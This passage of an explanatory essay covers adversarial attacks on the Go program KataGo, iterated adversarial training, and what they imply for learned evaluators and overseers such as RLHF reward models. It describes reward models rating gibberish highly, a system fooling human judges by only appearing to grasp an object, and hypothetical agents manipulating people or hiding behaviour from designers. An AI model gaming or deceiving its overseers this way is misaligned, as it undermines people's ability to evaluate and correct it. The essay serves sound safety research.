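Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Even without the ninth adversary, which no victim trained against, the ratio is about 15 to one.

The victim learned to resist each attack with a small fraction of the compute used to find it, but this advantage is limited because the defender can't train against an attack until somebody finds it. Developers who look for attacks themselves need compute for both the search and the training, and they have to find every serious weakness, while an outsider needs only one. A thousand GPU-days is also little compared with the roughly 28,000 used to train the final victim.

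The defenses make some attacks harder. The undefended Latest lost 72% of games at ten million visits, while the May 2023 network lost 17.5% at only 100,000, and the atari and stall adversaries rarely beat the final iterated victim at 4,096. But at lower search budgets, there is little sign that the defenses help. After about 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat Latest.

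Some evidence suggests that the victims learned more than a list of past attacks. The continuous adversary trained only against KataGo's official networks, yet the victims got steadily better at beating it over the first four rounds, then stopped improving. However, the ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it, so two different defenses had left some of the same weaknesses in place.

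Wu's explanation is that rings vary in too many ways for a few examples to cover. A ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none, the group inside may be alive or dead, and there may be kos or outside groups in the race. Six such features with two options each would give 64 combinations. If a program had to learn each one separately, and each attack took as much compute as the average round here, finding them all would take about 36,000 GPU-days. That is only a rough illustration, since training on one kind of ring evidently helps with some others. But it suggests that nine rounds were too few to rule out this approach, and that a much longer version would take a lot of compute unless attacks became easier to find.

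The other defenses had similar limits. The rule against early passing stopped one attack but made KataGo lose in certain seki positions, and the retrained robots beat their old adversaries but lost to new ones. So far, there is much stronger evidence that a defense can stop a specific attack than that the defended program will withstand the next one. Tseng and colleagues still think that training on enough attacks might fully protect a Go program.

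### Training against a population

Self-play gives an agent one kind of opponent, and iterated training adds one adversary at a time. Several other methods train the agent against a population of opponents, in the hope that their variety will expose more mistakes. Czempin and Gleave tested this in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). They trained victims against populations of opponents in two simulated games, then trained new adversaries against those victims. The new adversaries needed more training to succeed, and larger populations gave better protection. This is the right kind of test, but the games were much simpler than Go.

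DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league where the main agents practiced against "exploiters", agents trained to find their weaknesses. This was a form of adversarial training. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level against human players, but those players had not trained for millions of games against a frozen copy of it, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent that had.

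Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more systematic version of the same idea. It records how each agent in the population does against every other, calculates an equilibrium mixture of them, and trains a new agent to beat that mixture. It then adds the new agent to the population and repeats the process. If one of these agents discovered the cyclic attack, the attack would stay in the mixture for as long as it was useful, and later agents would have to deal with it. Discovering the attack would still take a lot of compute, since training one strong adversary in Go took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days and PSRO needs a new opponent in every round.

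DeepNash, another DeepMind program, uses a modified learning process that moves self-play towards an equilibrium instead of letting it cycle. It plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is about $10^{175}$ times larger than that of Go, so the size of Go is no obvious obstacle to using this method there. But DeepNash only approximates an equilibrium, and its good results against people and other programs don't measure how exploitable the approximation is.

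Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won heavily against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a poker program built with a type of method designed to approximate an equilibrium. Aiming for an equilibrium may well help, but the finished program still needs to be tested by attacking it.

Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO and DeepNash's method as possible routes to a robust Go program, but they tested neither.

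### Cheaper attacks and defenses that keep learning

Finding attacks took the most computation in iterated training, so Tseng and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce it. One is latent adversarial training, which changes the numbers inside a network instead of its input. In Go, a training program could push these numbers towards whatever makes the value head misjudge a position, without finding a sequence of moves that leads there, and then train the network to give the right answer anyway. However, some of these internal changes may correspond to nothing that could happen on a Go board, and resisting them might not help against real attacks. The method has had some success with image and language models, but Tseng and colleagues did not try it on KataGo.

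*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another way to look for weaknesses that takes little compute. Its method, MADRID, trains no adversary. It searches for situations in which an existing agent performs badly, using a "quality-diversity" algorithm, which keeps a varied collection of good finds instead of only the best one. This could suit KataGo's defense, which needs starting positions rather than opponents. A varied collection might also avoid the problem that each adversary tends to settle on one kind of ring. But in a normal game, an opponent may not be able to bring about the situations that MADRID finds.

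A different approach is to let the victim keep learning while adversaries train against it, or to have a server watch for users who seem to be probing the program for weaknesses. This might work well for a commercial service that controls access, but it would do little for KataGo, because anyone can download a network and train against a private copy that never changes. The resulting attack might still fail against newer versions, as the continuous adversary's fall from 65% to 3% shows.

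### How KataGo's current networks might fare

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. KataGo released a larger and stronger type of network that same month, but the researchers left it out because their modified code didn't support it.

The main run has changed a lot since then. In March and April 2026, KataGo's training site announced two very strong networks, both from an outside contributor working with the company ZhiziGo. The first trained mostly on KataGo's public data, so it has probably learned from many of the ring positions too. KataGo began moving to transformers in August. The site's announcements cover playing strength, speed and new releases, but not how any of these networks perform against a trained adversary.

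The results up to 2024 suggest that current KataGo networks would easily beat all the published adversaries, provided that KataGo still trains on positions from their attacks. They also suggest that an adversary trained against a current network could find another version of the cyclic attack, though a new architecture and two more years of training on ring positions may mean that this takes considerably more compute. Higher ratings against other KataGo networks don't show whether such an attack would work. Repeating the experiment that Tseng and colleagues ran in 2024 would settle the question. An existing adversary would train against the newest network for a few hundred GPU-days, and the two would then play each other at high search.

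## What follows for optimizers limited to permitted actions

The adversaries in Go and the robot games used only permitted moves, yet they brought about situations that trained agents misjudged. Outside games, limiting an optimizer to a fixed list of permitted actions may also fail to protect a learned evaluator that scores the resulting situations.

### The argument in three premises

The argument that it doesn't goes like this:

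1. A learned evaluator is badly wrong on some inputs.
2. An optimizer limited to permitted actions can produce only some inputs.
3. In the games that researchers tested, harmful errors lay among the inputs that the optimizer could produce, and training found them.

So limiting an optimizer's actions does not by itself protect the evaluator.

Few people dispute premise 1. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and Euan McLean of FAR.AI guess that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. They exclude trivial tasks such as tic-tac-toe, where a program can check every line of play.

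For premise 2, let $E$ be the set of inputs on which the evaluator makes harmful errors and $R$ the set of inputs that the optimizer can bring about. The limit protects the evaluator if $E$ and $R$ don't overlap, or if finding the overlap would take more search than anyone can do. $R$ is smaller than the set of legal inputs. The altered Go positions of Lan and colleagues were legal, but an opponent could reach them only if KataGo wasted a move. $R$ also depends on how the victim plays, because KataGo places half the stones. If KataGo never built large rings, the cyclic attack would fail even if the value head misjudged every ring.

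The number of possible move sequences in Go grows quickly over a game, even though each turn offers only a short list of valid moves, which Tseng and colleagues had counted as a reason to expect robustness. With about 250 choices per turn, ten turns allow about $10^{24}$ sequences, and the adversary's trap can take more than a hundred moves to build. In image recognition, limiting the size of the changes an attacker can make also leaves room for successful attacks. Gleave and McLean cite DiffPure, a defense for image classifiers. With it, a classifier gets 74% of ordinary test photographs right but only 43% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 parts in 255.

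The second half of premise 3, that training found the errors, was nearly false. In the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave recalls that after the team patched KataGo against the passing attack, they began to doubt that their method could beat it. They considered cancelling the run and let it continue mainly because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate rose sharply. If they had stopped, the experiment would have looked like evidence that legal moves couldn't hurt a patched KataGo. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of whether $E$ and $R$ overlap.

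One good counterexample is sufficient to show that limiting an optimizer to permitted actions is not always enough, but it does not show how often such limits work.

### Would a planner look for errors?

People often attach to these results the stronger claim that a planner that maximizes a learned value model through real actions will seek out that model's errors. Such a planner, which may have no opponent, considers many plans, predicts where each one leads, and carries out the plan whose outcome its value model scores highest.

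There is a good reason to believe some version of this, and it doesn't depend on Go. Write the score of a plan $a$ as its true value plus an error:

$$\hat V(a) = V(a) + \varepsilon(a).$$

Choosing the plan with the highest $\hat V$ favors plans with a high true value, but it also favors plans with a large positive error. How much harm this does depends on what the errors are like.

Suppose that the true values of plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value model scores almost every plan perfectly, but it gives one plan in 100,000, at random, 10 points too many. The results depend on how many plans the planner compares:

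| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is overrated | True value of the best plan, on average | True value of the chosen plan, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 4.9 | 1.5 |

The model scores 99.999% of plans correctly, but the most thorough planner gets the worst result because it almost always finds and picks an overrated plan. Frequent small errors are much less harmful. If the true values followed a bell curve and every score had a random error that followed one with half the spread, the winning plan's true value would average 80% of its score, and comparing more plans would keep improving the result.

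So the stronger claim requires errors large enough to make a bad plan outscore the best plan that really works. KataGo's error about rings is large, but a chance of winning can't exceed 100%. When KataGo is really winning, its value head gives a chance of about 99%, and a doomed ring can't score much higher. A planner that maximized this number would gain little by choosing false wins over real ones. Many other scores have no upper limit so close to the score of a good plan, which leaves more room for an error to produce the highest score.

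### The adversary, the victim and the planner

The Go adversary was not a planner of this kind. KataGo, its victim, is closer:

| | Go adversary | KataGo as victim | Planner with a learned value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose errors matter | KataGo's | Its own | Its own |
| What it tries to maximize | The true result | Its own faulty estimate | Its own faulty estimate |
| What leads it to the errors | Training on wins and losses | The adversary | Its own search, if anything |
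| Practice against a frozen evaluator | A long training run | None | Depends on how it learns |

The difference in reward both helps and hinders a planner in exploiting mistakes. The planner only has to reach a misjudged position, because the mistaken score is itself the reward, whereas the adversary still had to capture the ring before it got any reward. The planner also has better access, since it consults its value model about every plan, while the adversary's search queried only KataGo's policy head. But the adversary learned from true game results, which reliably showed which of KataGo's mistakes were real and could lose it the game. Those results also rewarded the adversary specifically for finding mistakes, while a planner gets just as much reward for a plan that deserves the same score.

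One incident in the Go experiments resembled the planner's situation. When the gift adversary dragged games out to the move limit, it may have been using legal moves to exploit the rule for scoring unfinished boards, without an opponent leading it to do so. But people wrote that rule by hand, so the incident isn't an example of a learned evaluator failing.

Practice against a frozen copy helped the adversary a great deal. An experienced Go player in the same LessWrong discussion says the adversary can set up the ring so that any unsuspecting opponent has few ways to ruin the plan by accident, or so that more ways remain but this particular network won't stumble into them. Training against one frozen network favors the second approach. The commenter says the adversary often blunders several times even after reaching a winning position, because its usual victim never punishes these mistakes.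 A different program with the same blind spot may punish them by luck, which would help explain the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

The comparison with the adversary is much better for a policy that trains for millions of episodes against an unchanging value model than for a planner that acts once in an unfamiliar situation, because the planner gets no such practice.

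### What KataGo's own search did

KataGo searched through legal moves for positions that its value head rated highly, yet it played into lost positions while estimating its chance of winning at above 99%. This is direct evidence that a planner guided by a faulty evaluator can fail badly using only permitted actions, with no sign of trouble in its own scores.

The KataGo result is much weaker evidence that the planner sought out the error. KataGo was usually confident of winning long before it had a ring, so it hardly needed one to raise its estimate. It let the adversary surround the ring because its value head did not detect the danger. It had also been maximizing value estimates in ordinary games for years without any known opponent exploiting the weakness. More search made KataGo harder to beat, which is the opposite of what happens in the last row of the example with a million plans.

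Several features of Go probably account for this. The search uses the true result whenever it reaches a finished game. It also assumes the opponent picks the replies worst for KataGo, so an overrated position makes a move look good only if the opponent can't reach a position KataGo rates lower. During training, self-play results also kept correcting the value head on the kinds of positions KataGo's own play reached. A planner in a factory or a market might have none of these features. Its search may stop long before any true outcome and include nothing that counters an overrated plan.

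Gleave and McLean's essay defines a system as robust if people can't practically exploit it to cause a catastrophe. A commenter makes the related point that one way to meet this definition is to make sure nobody tries. A system that can't be exploited is different from one that nobody will exploit, and until 2022 the available evidence about KataGo wasn't enough to tell which it was.

The stronger claim could be tested in Go. Researchers would freeze KataGo's network and train a new policy to reach positions that the network rates highly, with no reward for winning. If the policy's true results got worse while the network's ratings kept rising, the policy would be exploiting the evaluator. Predicted score would be a better target than the chance of winning because it can be wrong by much more, as KataGo's games against the pass-adversary showed. The opponent should be an ordinary player that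 isn't trying to cause errors, so that any errors the policy finds are due to its own optimization.

### When limits did help

Limits on actions weakened or blocked the attack in several games. The humanoid adversary in Sumo couldn't lie down without losing, and the cyclic adversary had no room for its trap on small Go boards. These limits gave real protection by removing harmful inputs from $R$, but nobody designed them for that purpose. To choose such a limit deliberately, a designer would need to know roughly where the evaluator's errors lie.

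Limiting what the victim could observe worked better in You Shall Not Pass, where the masked runner almost always beat the adversary but did much worse against a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues describe a trade-off in which extra observations help the victim in normal play but also give an adversary more to manipulate. The approach doesn't carry over easily to an evaluator that judges the optimizer's behavior, since the evaluator has to see that behavior.

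The blocker that flailed at random failed to beat the runner, even though it had the same body and permitted actions as the adversary that succeeded. Only the selection of actions differed, so the failure of random opponents supports the idea that optimization pressure makes permitted actions dangerous, though it might also look like further evidence that these agents are safe.

The amount of optimization needed to beat an agent varies a lot. Random moves were enough to beat an old KataGo network playing without search, while training the cyclic adversary took more than 100 times as much computation as training the pass-adversary. If training in other systems also removes the easiest errors to find first, a limit on actions could be adequate against a weak or briefly trained optimizer but fail against one with more computation.

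Limiting an optimizer to permitted actions can also be worthwhile because it caps the damage from an error. Gleave and McLean imagine a self-driving car with a faulty reward model. The car gets 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for a crash, but it gets 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Somebody who places those stickers can make the car drive in circles, which makes the passengers late but hurts nobody. Gleave and McLean compare this tolerance for error to the computer security practice of giving each program as few privileges as possible, so that a flaw in one can't do much harm. Limiting damage seems a stronger argument for a short list of permitted actions than protecting the evaluator.

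### Learned overseers

Gleave and McLean apply the Go results to proposals for making advanced AI systems safe. Many of these use a "helper" model to train or check the "main" system that will act in the world. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare a language model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Because the main system trains to raise the helper's score, the two have what Gleave and McLean call an "inherently adversarial relationship". This holds even if the main system has no goal of deceiving anyone, since the training algorithm itself can be the optimizer.

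Their essay also contains the best support for the stronger claim, which comes from outside Go. A language model's only permitted action is to produce text. Gleave and McLean point to a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues in which reward models gave high scores to gibberish. They also mention a training process that learned to fool human judges by only appearing to grasp an object. Neither case involved an opponent, and in both, as with the planner, the reward came from the evaluator's own judgment. These examples show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is or whether an ordinary amount of training is enough to cause it.

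They rate several proposals, and call the ratings subjective:

| Proposal | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly amplifying an imitator and training on the result | High | Low | Medium |
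| Using the helper only to audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings depend mostly on incentives. An imitator gets no credit for a behavior that its demonstrations don't contain, however highly some evaluator might rate it. A commenter suggests an exception. If an agent can act in the world while it learns to imitate people, it might install surveillance or make people more predictable so that they become easier to imitate. Gleave replies that training on a fixed set of demonstrations would penalize this, because people don't normally do it. Reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for matching what a person would choose could encourage it, though the agent would have trouble discovering it. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a system could raise its score by using ordinary actions to change its evaluator's inputs.

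If permitted actions don't protect the helper, an alternative is to limit how hard the main system optimizes. RLHF usually does this with a penalty. The policy $\pi$ trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as $\pi$ comes to favor outputs that $\pi_0$ would rarely produce. A larger $\beta$ keeps them closer together.

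A simpler method draws $N$ outputs from a model that imitates people and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes any output at most $N$ times as likely as before. If the original model produces an overrated output once in 100,000 tries, the best of 100 will be overrated at most 0.1% of the time, as in the first row of the earlier example. Gleave and McLean cite results by Gao and colleagues (2022) in which this method worked about as well as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the original model, but large values of $N$ take too much computation. Both methods lose some performance because they also limit how often the system produces good outputs that are rare in the original model.

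Another of their suggestions is to return the main system to an earlier checkpoint whenever people correct the reward model, then train it again with the corrected version. The reward model then only has to avoid rewarding the same exploit twice. A large difference between the old and new runs would suggest that the old run had found an exploit.

### Is it only a matter of more feedback?

A commenter whom Gleave addresses as Ryan thinks this worry is mostly mistaken for RLHF. If the main system finds outputs that the reward model overrates, people see those outputs in the next batch they judge and mark them down, and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model therefore only has to be right most of the time about what the current policy does. On this view, a fragile reward model means that developers need feedback more often, which makes training more expensive but not dangerous.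 He also expects companies to notice such failures early, because they make products worse.

Gleave first answered that people might have to supply exponentially many corrections if each one fixed only one exploit. He also feared that rewarding bad behavior even briefly might create a part of the system that works against its designers, and that later training might teach that part to hide instead of removing it.

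By July 2023, he had come to agree with Ryan in part. He accepted that for RLHF with regular human feedback, the problem was mostly sample efficiency. At worst, the system would move from one exploit to the next, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He no longer treated lasting damage as a central concern. But he didn't accept that the argument extends to tasks too complex for people to judge, because nobody can recognize and correct the exploits in those tasks, and the helper models meant to make up for this may have exploitable errors of their own. Ryan thinks a similar argument does cover methods that use helper models.

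The nine rounds of attack and defense in Go, which came later, fit part of each view. Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it had just trained against, which is the sort of local correction Ryan relies on, but the correction worked poorly against the next version of the attack. These experiments can't settle the disagreement, because the rules of Go always determine who won, and the disagreement is mainly about tasks where no such result is available.

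Other readers doubt that the Go results matter outside Go. One commenter in the July discussion called them "a curiosity at best", arguing that the attack exploits a weakness of one type of network that new training would almost certainly fix. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had also thought the flaw belonged to one program, but changed their mind after learning that other top programs share it. Later work by Tseng and colleagues also counts against the first commenter's objection, because a program with a different type of network had the same weakness and new training hadn't removed it by May 2024.

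Another commenter in the July discussion found the results unsurprising for the opposite reason. This person had helped find a way to exploit AlphaZero at Connect Four in 2018, and wondered why demonstrations like these change so few minds. Before Gleave started, about half the people who commented on his plan thought he was very unlikely to find such a weakness in Go, and the other half thought it obviously existed and wasn't worth demonstrating. Gleave expected a weakness but was unsure how hard it would be to find. After the experiments, he was less confident that robustness improves with scale.

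Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they infer from its defeat that many other systems are probably vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. Both inferences seem reasonable for systems that face a determined attacker. For a planner with no opponent, whether they hold depends on how hard it optimizes, how large its evaluator's errors are, and whether true outcomes correct those errors before it acts on them.
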